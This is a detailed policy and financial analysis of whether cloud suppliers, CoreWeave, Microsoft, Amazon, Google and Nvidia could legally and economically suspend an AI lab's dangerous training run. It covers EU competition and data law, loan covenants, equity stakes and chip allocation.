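*Hilti* (1991) is the most difficult precedent for a supplier that cuts off a lab to protect the public. Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, partly on the ground that they were unsafe. The EU's lower court rejected this defense because public authorities were responsible for dealing with dangerous products, and Hilti had not reported its concerns to them. A dominant cloud company that cut off a rival lab could face the same objection, especially since the EU's AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The company would be on safer legal ground if it reported the danger first and suspended only the dangerous run.

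These rules apply only to dominant companies. Courts generally presume dominance above a market share of 50 percent, but can find it below that. Anthropic's ability to use several suppliers would again weigh against a finding of dominance. A joint refusal by suppliers would carry extra risk because a separate EU rule forbids anticompetitive agreements even between companies that aren't dominant. Suppliers can defend such an agreement if it produces benefits that consumers share, but they must prove that the restriction was necessary.

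### The Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, makes it easier for customers to change cloud companies. The table shows its main switching rules.

| Subject | Rule when a customer switches |
|---|---|
| Notice from the customer | No more than two months |
| Transition | Normally up to 30 days, or up to seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible |
| Service during the transition | The supplier must help with the move and keep the service running |
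| Data retrieval | At least 30 more days after the transition |
| Switching fees | Limited to the supplier's costs until January 12, 2027, then banned |

None of these rules prevents a supplier from ending the contract. A supplier that gives a lab 30 days' notice does not have to extend the notice period to two months, because the two-month limit applies to customers who want to leave. The ban on switching fees does not cover early-termination penalties, so a lab could still owe money on a take-or-pay contract.

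The Act's rules on unfair terms are more useful to a lab that has been cut off. A term is presumed unfair if it lets the company that imposed it terminate on unreasonably short notice without "serious grounds". Whether the notice is too short depends partly on how easily the customer can find a comparable service. Strong evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would probably count as serious grounds, but a vague suspicion might not. A term is also presumed unfair if it stops the customer from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after termination. A European startup could use this to demand its checkpoints from AWS, whose standard terms don't promise access after termination for cause.

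These protections cover terms about data access and use, and remedies for breaking or ending data-related obligations, so a supplier could argue that they don't cover a simple chip rental. They also apply only to terms that one company imposed on another, and a large lab that negotiated its contract would struggle to show that its terms were imposed. The switching rules cover on-demand access to shared computing resources for customers in the EU. They may not cover a cluster reserved for one lab, and usually wouldn't cover an American lab's training run in Texas.

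### The EU and UK cloud inquiries

On December 8, 2026, the European Commission announced that AWS and Microsoft's Azure were the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places extra duties on very large digital platforms (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission had opened its investigations in November 2025 and given its preliminary view in June 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns*, 2026).

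The two companies will have to let customers move data and switch between software services more easily, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*. They have six months to comply, and could face fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide annual revenue if they don't. A separate inquiry into whether the DMA suits cloud computing is still open.

Designating a company as a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) does not mean finding it dominant, and the DMA has no general rule requiring cloud companies to keep every customer. Its rule against disproportionate termination conditions is mainly meant to stop platforms from making it hard for users to leave. The DMA also restricts gatekeepers' use of business customers' private data to compete with them. If AWS monitored a lab's training for safety reasons, it would need to keep what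 it learned away from its own model developers.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a broad cloud investigation in 2025. DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation* reported that further investigations would consider whether to give AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status". This status would let the CMA impose rules on each company's conduct.

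The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has since moved further on Microsoft's software than on cloud services. On October 16, 2026, it said AWS and Microsoft could do more to remove barriers to switching and to using several clouds, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published the same day, would give Microsoft strategic market status for its business software. The consultation on that proposal has closed. Neither step would stop a cloud company from suspending a dangerous customer, though easier switching would help the customer resume work elsewhere.

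### Which cut-offs are safest?

The table ranks ways to cut off a lab from least to most legally risky under US law. A supplier dominant in the EU would face more risk if it acted without an official order.

| What the supplier does | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys a binding order that requires suspension | Very low | Even the OpenAI contract allows it |
| Decides alone not to accept a new order or renew | Low | Companies can usually choose their customers |
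| Terminates for convenience with full notice | Low | The supplier does not have to prove a breach |
| Suspends under a clear security clause | Low to moderate | The lab may dispute the evidence |
| Terminates over a disputed breach | Moderate to high | If the supplier is wrong, it has broken the contract |
| Suspends without any contractual right | High | Damages and a possible order to restore service |
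| Agrees with competitors to cut off the lab | Very high | Triple damages, with safety a doubtful defense |

A supplier without a security clause or an official order would have to choose between legal safety and speed. It could decline the next order or give full notice with little legal risk, but that may come too late to stop the current run. To stop the run immediately, it would have to break its contract, and it might be willing to pay damages if it thought the danger was serious enough.

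## Can a specialised GPU cloud afford to refuse a large lab?

CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs), could probably survive a 90-day suspension of one large contract, which would cost it about $600 million in fees. The bigger danger is that CoreWeave borrows against its customers' contracts, so a long suspension or a termination could let its lenders demand early repayment. CoreWeave might recover much of the loss by renting the chips to someone else, but it would probably need its lenders' cooperation.

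### Dependence on a few customers

Two customers provided 54 percent of CoreWeave's revenue between July and September 2026. Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, took the figures from the company's quarterly filing, which identifies customers only by letter and may reassign the letters from one filing to the next, so readers can't tell from it whether either customer is an AI lab. In its annual report, CoreWeave (2026) did name Microsoft as its largest customer for 2025.

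| Period | Share of CoreWeave's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 73% from three customers |
| 2024 | 77% from two customers |
| 2025 | 67% from Microsoft |
| July to September 2026 | 30% and 24% from two unnamed customers |

CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, has also become less dependent on a single customer. At the start of 2025, one customer accounted for about 85 percent of it. By that autumn, no customer accounted for more than about 35 percent, according to *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. The backlog has since grown from $55.6 billion to $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026, about ten times the revenue CoreWeave expects for 2026.

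OpenAI's commitments of up to $22.4 billion equal about 17 percent of CoreWeave's current backlog. Meta's equal at least 27 percent, counting its $14.2 billion order from 2025 and the $21 billion commitment announced in early 2026. Both shares are rough, because CoreWeave has already delivered some of this capacity and Meta has signed other agreements. But they suggest that losing OpenAI would no longer threaten most of CoreWeave's future income.

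CoreWeave has to keep its machines running to earn the revenue in its backlog, which it says is subject to "delivery and availability of service requirements". Suspending service would therefore delay or cancel some of that revenue, even if the contract survived.

Other suppliers depend on a few customers. Sean found that Nebius got 33 percent of its revenue from one customer in the same quarter. Nscale's customers include Microsoft and Anthropic, each large enough to fill whole data centers.

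Oracle is much larger and older, with a big software business, but its AI backlog is heavily concentrated. It had about $523 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of November 2025, and its OpenAI contract is worth about $300 billion. If OpenAI pays that evenly over five years, Oracle will receive $60 billion a year, more than its entire revenue of about $57 billion in the year to May 2025. At that rate, a 90-day suspension would cost Oracle about $15 billion in revenue. The credit-rating agency Moody's warned in September 2025 that Oracle was relying on a small number of AI customers.

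### How a contract pays for chips

CoreWeave could not buy all its chips with its own money. It expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, about three times its revenue. Much of its borrowing works like this:

1. A customer signs a take-or-pay contract for several years.
2. CoreWeave puts the contract into a subsidiary, which borrows against it. The lenders get a claim on the subsidiary's assets, including the chips.
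3. The subsidiary draws the loan in stages and uses it to buy the chips.
4. The customer's payments go to the subsidiary, which pays its running costs and then the interest and principal. CoreWeave can use what is left, within limits set by the lenders.

The lenders are relying mainly on the customer. If Meta has promised to pay for five years, for example, they can worry less about whether CoreWeave itself will do well, so they charge less interest. Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that CoreWeave was discussing a new contract-backed loan at 7 to 7.5 percent interest, about half the yield on its riskier bonds. At current rates, it does not plan to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027. CoreWeave therefore needs lenders to keep believing that its customer contracts will produce steady payments.

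CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed in May, covers a $3.1 billion loan to a subsidiary. The loan depends on two contracts with customers whose names CoreWeave redacted. Once the subsidiary has finished drawing the loan, the lenders require its income after running costs to be at least 1.35 times its loan payments, measured over three months. At that minimum, the subsidiary could lose about a quarter of this income and still pay its lenders, but a one-month suspension of both contracts would reduce it by a third.

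The subsidiary must also keep a reserve equal to three months' interest and one month's principal. The reserve would cover the interest during a 90-day suspension, but not all the principal.

### What lenders could do about a cut-off

The $3.1 billion loan is in default if the customer contracts are "suspended or enjoined" for any reason. The subsidiary then has 90 days to replace the affected contract with a similar one from a comparable customer. A short suspension would probably do little harm, because the lenders can act only while a default continues.

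CoreWeave might also argue that suspending service is not a default, since the customer contract stays in force. But a wrongful suspension could trigger another clause, which covers serious breaches of that contract by the subsidiary.

Termination is more dangerous for CoreWeave because the 90-day grace period does not apply. The clause refers to the two customer contracts together, so CoreWeave could argue that ending only one of them is not a default. If it lost that argument, lenders holding more than half the debt could demand immediate repayment and take control of the chips.

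Repaying the loan early would also be expensive. In the first year, the subsidiary would owe a penalty roughly equal to the present value of the interest the lenders would have earned over the rest of the term. In the second year, the penalty would fall to 2 percent, or up to $62 million.

Lenders' influence over a suspension comes from what they could do afterward, since these terms give them no direct veto. They might do nothing, because lenders that seized the chips would need someone to run them and a new customer to pay for them. They would often do better to waive the default and let CoreWeave fix the problem.

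Lenders have a clearer say over changes to a customer's contract. The subsidiary needs their consent to change an important term if the change would seriously harm its business or its ability to repay. If CoreWeave and a lab agreed to add a clause letting CoreWeave suspend dangerous training runs without charging fees, lenders could object that the clause made their income less certain.

The terms are stricter for a loan secured on one of OpenAI's contracts. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) requires a lead bank's consent for changes to important terms that are material to the lenders, even if the changes do not hurt them. The lead banks, Morgan Stanley and MUFG, cannot withhold consent unreasonably, and each keeps its consent right only while it holds more than half of its original share of the loan.

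This loan is tied to an OpenAI contract dated March 7, 2025. The public suspension terms are from the separate May contract, so CoreWeave may have different rights to suspend the service this loan pays for.

### How quickly a suspension would break the OpenAI loan's terms

The OpenAI loan also includes a test that CoreWeave could fail within weeks of a suspension. At the end of each month, the amount CoreWeave has billed OpenAI over the previous three months must be at least 85 percent of the amount in the lenders' financial plan. CoreWeave can make up a shortfall by putting its own money into the subsidiary.

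Suppose the plan expects $200 million a month and billing has been exactly on plan. If CoreWeave then suspends the whole service for three months and charges nothing, about two weeks of that suspension would be enough to fail the test.

| End of month | Service during the month | Billed over three months | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspended | $400m | 67% |
| 2 | Suspended | $200m | 33% |
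| 3 | Suspended | $0 | 0% |
| 4 | Running | $200m | 33% |
| 5 | Running | $400m | 67% |
| 6 | Running | $600m | 100% |

CoreWeave would have to put in about $510 million over the first three months to keep passing. The money would only move from one part of the company to another, so CoreWeave would not lose it, but it would need to have the cash available.

Since October 28, 2026, CoreWeave has been able to count such payments for no more than three months in a row. On a literal reading, it would fail the test in the fourth month, even though OpenAI's service was running again, and would have to ask the lenders for a waiver. CoreWeave could avoid this by keeping the suspension shorter or by suspending only some of OpenAI's servers.

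The formula compares each bill with the cash the plan expects a year later, which suggests that OpenAI has about 360 days to pay. If so, CoreWeave could fail the test long before the suspension reduced OpenAI's payments.

### The cost of 90 days

CoreWeave's first deal with OpenAI, from March 2025, was worth up to $11.9 billion over about five years:

$11.9 billion ÷ 60 months ≈ $198 million a month

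A 90-day suspension with fees canceled would therefore cost about $595 million. The table compares this with CoreWeave's finances in the third quarter of 2026, as Dina reported them.

| | Amount | The $595m loss as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $3.66bn | 16% |
| Quarterly interest | $846m | 70% |
| Quarterly operating income | $207m | 287% |
| Customer prepayments and deposits expected over the next three months | About $9bn | 7% |

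The loss would have turned CoreWeave's operating profit into an operating loss of about $390 million, and the company was already losing money after interest. CoreWeave would save some electricity while the chips were idle, but most of its costs would continue. It leases many of its data centers for several years at a fixed capacity, so it has to pay for the space even when no one is using it.

But CoreWeave can raise far more than $595 million. In the same quarter, it sold about $4.2 billion of convertible notes, a type of debt that investors can exchange for shares, and closed a $2.6 billion loan. It could probably raise the cash if it had enough warning of a suspension.

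CoreWeave would find it harder to suspend its largest customer, which paid about $1.1 billion in the quarter, more than CoreWeave's entire interest bill. If it suspended both of its two largest customers, it would lose almost $2 billion a quarter.

The effect on future borrowing could outlast the suspension. CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September. If lenders decided its contracts were less reliable and eventually charged one percentage point more on that amount, it would pay an extra $469 million a year. Lenders might react less strongly if CoreWeave had a clear contractual right to suspend the customer and good evidence of danger. One analyst quoted by Dina already considers CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business", so it has less room for mistakes than a hyperscaler.

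### Renting the chips to someone else

CoreWeave would find it easier to refuse a lab if another customer wanted the same chips, and demand has been strong in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in August that CoreWeave's capacity was effectively sold out. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said prices for the newest Nvidia chips were "setting new highs" and older chips were also renting well. Intrator has an interest in making demand sound strong, but customers' spending supports his claim. Anthropic, for example, has been paying much more for short-term compute than it pays under its long contracts.

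Suppose CoreWeave terminates a contract worth $200 million a month, leaves the chips idle for one month and then rents them out for 20 percent more. It would lose $200 million in the idle month and earn an extra $40 million in each month after that, so it would recover the loss after five months with the new customer and be better off from then on. This leaves out legal costs and any penalties on its loans.

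A temporary suspension is harder to offset in this way. The lab still has a right to return, so CoreWeave can offer the chips only for a short period, and OpenAI's May contract requires CoreWeave to use its best efforts to restore service. CoreWeave may therefore have a financial reason to prefer termination, even if a short pause would deal with the danger.

The lenders could also complicate a sale to someone else. The subsidiary behind the $3.1 billion loan is barred from signing service contracts outside its two existing customer agreements, so it would probably need the lenders' permission to take on a new customer. But one of those agreements includes a procedure for proposing a replacement customer, and the lenders' consent is automatic if CoreWeave judges in good faith that the replacement's credit is at least as good as the original customer's. Meta might qualify, but a young lab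 with little revenue probably would not.

The most likely replacement customer is another large lab. Switching to one would still stop the dangerous run, though it might speed up a competitor's. CoreWeave could also split the chips among smaller customers, but it would have to negotiate more contracts, and the lenders might consider those customers riskier.

A sold-out market does not guarantee a new tenant for every site, either. Microsoft has withdrawn from one of Nscale's sites, and a supplier in that position must find another customer that wants the same location, power supply and delivery date. Working chips are easier to rent out than an unfinished building. Nvidia has promised to rent some of CoreWeave's unsold capacity, which reduces CoreWeave's risk on those chips.

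Meta's 2023 contract with CoreWeave requires Meta to pay any shortfall after a valid termination, so CoreWeave would lose little money by ending the contract, provided it could prove the breach and collect the payment. CoreWeave may not have the same protection with OpenAI.

### The price of a disaster

CoreWeave could also lose money by continuing to serve a dangerous customer. It warned investors in its annual report that customers' use of AI could expose it to "collateral reputational harm" and legal liability. Other customers and investors might abandon CoreWeave if it ignored a warning while a lab was training a model and criminals later used that model to cause a disaster.

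Suppose CoreWeave expects such a disaster to cost it $20 billion in lost business and legal claims. A suspension that costs $600 million would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of the disaster by more than 3 percentage points. If there were a 50 percent chance that the lab would finish the run elsewhere, CoreWeave would need to believe the initial risk was above 6 percent.

A purely profit-seeking CoreWeave would tolerate much higher risks than the public would. If the same disaster would cost society $1 trillion, the $600 million suspension would be worthwhile to the public for a reduction of only 0.06 percentage points in its probability. CoreWeave's shareholders would bear only a small part of that harm, and OpenAI's promise to cover certain legal claims would reduce their share further.

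This calculation also treats the two costs as equally certain. CoreWeave would lose the fees immediately but might never know whether the suspension had prevented anything. A manager who stopped a run would have to explain the loss to investors the next quarter, but would usually have nothing to explain after letting it continue.

### Pressure from large customers

Large customers can use the same dependence to influence suppliers. CoreWeave told investors that customers may put "considerable pressure" on it to deliver capacity quickly, and that they influence which features it develops. Customers also decide which chips it buys. When it filed its 2025 annual report, it was using only Nvidia GPUs because its customers' contracts required them.

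CoreWeave also needs these customers to keep ordering. Its quarterly revenue rose by $2.3 billion in the year to September 2026, and about 90 percent of the increase came from existing customers, Sean reported. A lab that objected to safety questions could threaten to give its next order to Nebius or Oracle without breaking its current contract, so CoreWeave might decide not to ask them.

The shortage of chips weakens a lab's threat to leave, because the lab might wait months for similar capacity elsewhere. CoreWeave is in its strongest position when a lab wants to place a new order, other customers are waiting, and no lender has yet financed the contract. At that point, it could ask for the right to suspend dangerous training runs, and lenders could take that right into account when setting the loan's terms.

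## Do suppliers' shares in AI labs give them control?

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, but none of them can use its shares to stop a training run. Amazon's and Google's holdings carry almost no voting rights, and Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on the board of OpenAI's parent nonprofit in 2024. The investments give these suppliers more contact with the labs' executives and more confidential information than a company that only rents out chips would normally get. They also give each supplier a financial reason not to cut off a lab, because damaging the lab's business would reduce the value of the supplier's own stake.

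### How a credit-for-equity deal works

In a credit-for-equity deal, a cloud company invests in a lab, and the lab agrees to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. The investment can be cash or credits that the lab can spend only on the investor's cloud services. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report on three partnerships, calls this arrangement "circular spending".

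Amazon's first deal with Anthropic, from September 2023, is a simple example. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. Suppose AWS spends 60 cents to provide each dollar of service:

1. Amazon pays Anthropic $4 billion and receives notes that can convert into shares.
2. Anthropic pays AWS $800 million a year, or $4 billion in total.
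3. AWS spends $2.4 billion on chips, power and buildings to provide the service.

Amazon gets its $4 billion back as cloud revenue and has in effect paid $2.4 billion for a $4 billion stake. The deal is less attractive if chips are scarce, because AWS could have sold the same capacity to someone else.

A supplier has more leverage over a lab when it invests cloud credits instead of cash. Amazon invested cash in Anthropic, so if AWS had cut Anthropic off after one year, Anthropic would still have had $3.2 billion of it to spend on another cloud. Unused AWS credits would have been worthless elsewhere.

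Amazon's investment now covers a much smaller share of Anthropic's cloud bill. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade. Anthropic therefore has to fund at least three-quarters of that spending with money from its customers and other investors.

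FTC staff found an internal document in which one cloud company described its risk as limited, because it could resell the equipment built for its partner AI lab or use it internally. Those options would also reduce its losses if it cut the lab off.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's computing have shrunk with each recent renegotiation.

| Date | Computing | Investment and other terms |
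|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | Microsoft invests $1bn and may appoint a director, but never does |
| January 2023 | Exclusivity continues | Microsoft invests $10bn more, with no right to appoint a director |
| January 2025 | Microsoft gets a right of first refusal on new capacity | OpenAI may build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training |
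| October 2025 | The right of first refusal ends, and OpenAI agrees to buy $250bn more of Microsoft's cloud services | Microsoft holds about 27%, worth about $135bn |
| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud | Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but not an exclusive one |

Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI's training was greatest before 2025, when OpenAI needed its permission to rent chips from anyone else, even if Microsoft refused to supply more. The right of first refusal that followed was weaker, because OpenAI only had to offer Microsoft the work first and could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft gave up that right in an October 2025 agreement with OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). It could still delay a run on its own machines, but OpenAI would be free to move the work to Oracle or CoreWeave.

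OpenAI soon used its new freedom to make a deal with Amazon. Early in 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium capacity, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm. In the April agreement, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling them, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

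The partnership also had a clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The clause would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced how the companies changed it:

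- By 2023, they had reportedly tied AGI to whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.
- In October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI.
- In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the clause was dead.

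The AGI clause gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft but never gave Microsoft a say in what OpenAI trained. The October 2025 agreement even limited Microsoft's own training runs. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within compute thresholds well above the size of the leading systems of the time. This limit probably had a commercial purpose, but it shows that a contract between companies can cap the size of a training run. Microsoft did not mention the limit when it announced the April changes.

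### What Microsoft could influence

British merger law distinguishes "material influence" over a company, such as the ability to block some of its plans, from "de facto control", the ability to determine its policy. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and to a high degree, but did not control it.

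Microsoft's formal rights as an investor in OpenAI were modest. It could veto some decisions, but these vetoes were mostly typical protections for a financial investor. It had no right to appoint a director, and it could send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board only from December 2023 to July 2024. The CMA thought Microsoft had more influence through its control of OpenAI's computing, which let it put "significant pressure" on the lab.

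Most of the CMA's examples are redacted, and the readable ones concern business deals. In 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work, and products. The contract also left the choice of models to OpenAI, so Microsoft had no formal say over what OpenAI trained, though it could affect how quickly OpenAI got its chips.

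Microsoft used its influence most visibly in November 2023, after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Two days later, Microsoft said it had hired Altman, then offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom had threatened to resign. OpenAI announced Altman's return four days after the dismissal, along with a largely new board. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff also played an important part.

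Microsoft did all this without a vote, because it could offer OpenAI's staff new jobs and owned the computers they needed. But it used this power to keep OpenAI running under the same chief executive, which also protected its investment. A shareholder with the same power might be much less willing to use it to stop a profitable project.

The CMA reached its decision in March 2025, before Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, so Microsoft probably has less influence today. In 2024, the CMA had also examined Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon. It decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. It did not need to decide whether Amazon had, because Anthropic's UK business was too small for the merger rules to apply.

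### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic on different terms, shown here as of spring 2026.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | $42.2bn of convertible notes and $32bn of non-voting preferred stock | About 14% of the company, with a contractual limit of 15% |
| Estimated value when Anthropic was worth $965bn | $135bn to $160bn | About $135bn |
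| New investment | $5bn, with up to $20bn more to follow | $10bn, with up to $30bn more if Anthropic meets milestones |

The holder of a convertible note is a lender, with no shareholder vote, until the note turns into shares. Amazon's preferred stock also had no vote. Preferred stock usually entitles its owner to be paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closed. By late October, Anthropic's convertible notes had in effect become shares, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

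Converting its investment into Anthropic shares did not give Amazon a meaningful vote. Strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share only when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

Even voting shares would not give a supplier control of Anthropic. The company gave its seven co-founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so a supplier that bought every Class A share would have at most 49.9 percent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but outside investors cannot.

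Shareholders have some legal rights that an ordinary supplier lacks. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law lets large shareholders sue directors who ignore this duty, even if their shares have no vote. Shareholders with a proper purpose can also inspect board minutes and some other company records. Amazon could use these rights if it thought Anthropic's directors had ignored a serious danger. But a lawsuit would probably take longer than a training run, and judges give directors a lot of freedom in how they balance these interests.

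The conditions on the funding Amazon and Google have promised Anthropic reward growth in revenue and computing capacity. A future investor could instead make some of its funding depend on safety tests, but Anthropic would have less reason to accept such a condition now that it can raise money from the public.

### A hearing and better information

FTC staff found that investors' rights varied across the three partnerships. At least one partnership let the cloud company's leaders consult with or advise the lab, and at least one required the lab to give advance notice of important decisions. One person served on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. The report is heavily redacted to protect confidential information, so it often does not identify which companies had which rights.

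The cloud companies also received a lot of confidential information, including:

- labs' revenue, customer numbers and other financial data
- model specifications and development methods
- plans for future data centers and chips

Some suppliers received technical knowledge through engineers who worked inside the lab. One company called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing it on. Such an engineer might hear that a model had done unexpectedly well on a biology test, which CoreWeave could not learn from its power meters.

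Information about a lab's future computing needs could be especially useful for safety, because a supplier that has it could raise safety questions well before the lab places its next order. One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

It is hard to tell how much of this access comes from owning shares. Amazon's engineers help Anthropic use Trainium and ask Anthropic for advice on new designs, and they would probably do so even if Amazon had invested nothing. This technical work may give Amazon more leverage than its shares do, because Anthropic would have to rewrite some of its software to move a Trainium job to other chips. The FTC noted that OpenAI was apparently still moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their first deal.

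The FTC's published examples mostly concern products, finances and engineering rather than dangerous capabilities. Microsoft is a partial exception. When it gave up its observer's seat, a spokesperson said it would keep receiving information from OpenAI and that there would be regular stakeholder meetings, partly to improve collaboration on "safety and security". A supplier can raise a concern at such a meeting, but the lab does not have to act on it.

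### What a cut-off would cost a shareholder

The table estimates how much each supplier would lose on paper if cutting off the lab reduced the lab's value by 10 or 50 percent. For Microsoft, it applies the 27 percent stake from October 2025 to the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI reported in *OpenAI Files for IPO, One Week After Rival Anthropic* (Torres, 2026). The estimated loss may be too high, because newer investors have probably reduced Microsoft's percentage.

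| Investment | Value | Loss from a 10% fall | Loss from a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $230bn | $23bn | $115bn |
| Google in Anthropic | $135bn | $14bn | $68bn |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $135bn to $160bn | $14bn to $16bn | $68bn to $80bn |

The Anthropic figures use the $965 billion valuation from the spring. The company's market value was about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press, so Amazon and Google could now lose nearly twice as much.

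A fall of around 10 percent seems plausible if one supplier suspended a training run for a few months. The lab would release its next model late, but it would keep its current models and most of its customers. A 50 percent fall is more likely if the lab permanently lost its main supplier and could not find enough chips elsewhere.

The supplier would lose fees as well. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of the total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reported that OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June. Microsoft might find that debt harder to collect during a dispute.

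If Microsoft suspended all service to OpenAI for 90 days and OpenAI's value fell by 10 percent, Microsoft would lose up to $33 billion: $10 billion in revenue and $23 billion on its shares. But it would also lose more than an ordinary supplier if OpenAI caused a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost Microsoft $100 billion in lost business and legal claims, and would also make its OpenAI shares worthless:

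| | Without shares | With a 27% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the suspension | $10bn | $33bn |
| Cost of the disaster | $100bn | $330bn |
| Reduction in risk that would justify the suspension | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

In this example, the shares don't affect whether a suspension is worthwhile, because they increase both costs in the same proportion. If the suspension reduced OpenAI's value by 20 percent, it would cost $56 billion, and Microsoft would need to reduce the risk by 17 points to justify it. Shares therefore discourage a supplier most from cut-offs that would do the lab lasting damage, less from a short pause, and hardly at all from a private warning.

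The calculation probably still understates executives' reluctance, because investors would notice the loss immediately. Microsoft's shares fell more than 3 percent in early December after a report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled below its target, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026). Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, and a fall in Anthropic's value could turn such gains into losses. But neither company borrows against its AI contracts as CoreWeave does, so a paper loss would be much less likely to threaten its survival.

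Suppliers also have ways to recover some of the loss. Microsoft can keep using OpenAI's models under its license until 2032. Google has its own Gemini models, which might win some of Anthropic's customers. Microsoft has committed $5 billion to Anthropic, and Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI would give Amazon stakes in both labs. If customers left one lab for the other, a supplier with shares in both would recover part of its loss. But its shares in the rival would strengthen any claim that it was only using safety as a pretext.

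## What control does Nvidia have over who gets its chips?

Nvidia has the most control before it delivers its chips, and little practical power to stop anyone from using them afterward. Demand exceeds supply, so Nvidia can choose which orders to fill first. In 2026 it reportedly told some small cloud companies that they could rent out their chips only to customers Nvidia approved. That condition resembles a veto over which labs get compute, though Nvidia's reported reasons for it were commercial.

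### Who gets chips first

In August 2026, customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's sales doubling in its next financial year, but the company expected to make only enough for growth of about 70 percent, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). On those figures, it could fill about 85 percent of the demand (1.7 ÷ 2). Nvidia also expected in August that the shortage would last until at least early 2028. Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the company has since raised its growth forecast to roughly 75 percent.

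Nvidia therefore has to decide who waits. In early 2024, then chief executive Jensen Huang said he tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided selling to companies that would not use them immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI customers are scared to be seen courting other AI chipmakers*. The second policy favors buyers that already have a building and enough electricity. Neither policy concerns what the buyer plans to train. Huang resigned in November 2026, and chief financial officer Colette Kress is running the company until the board finds a successor. The new chief executive may allocate chips differently.

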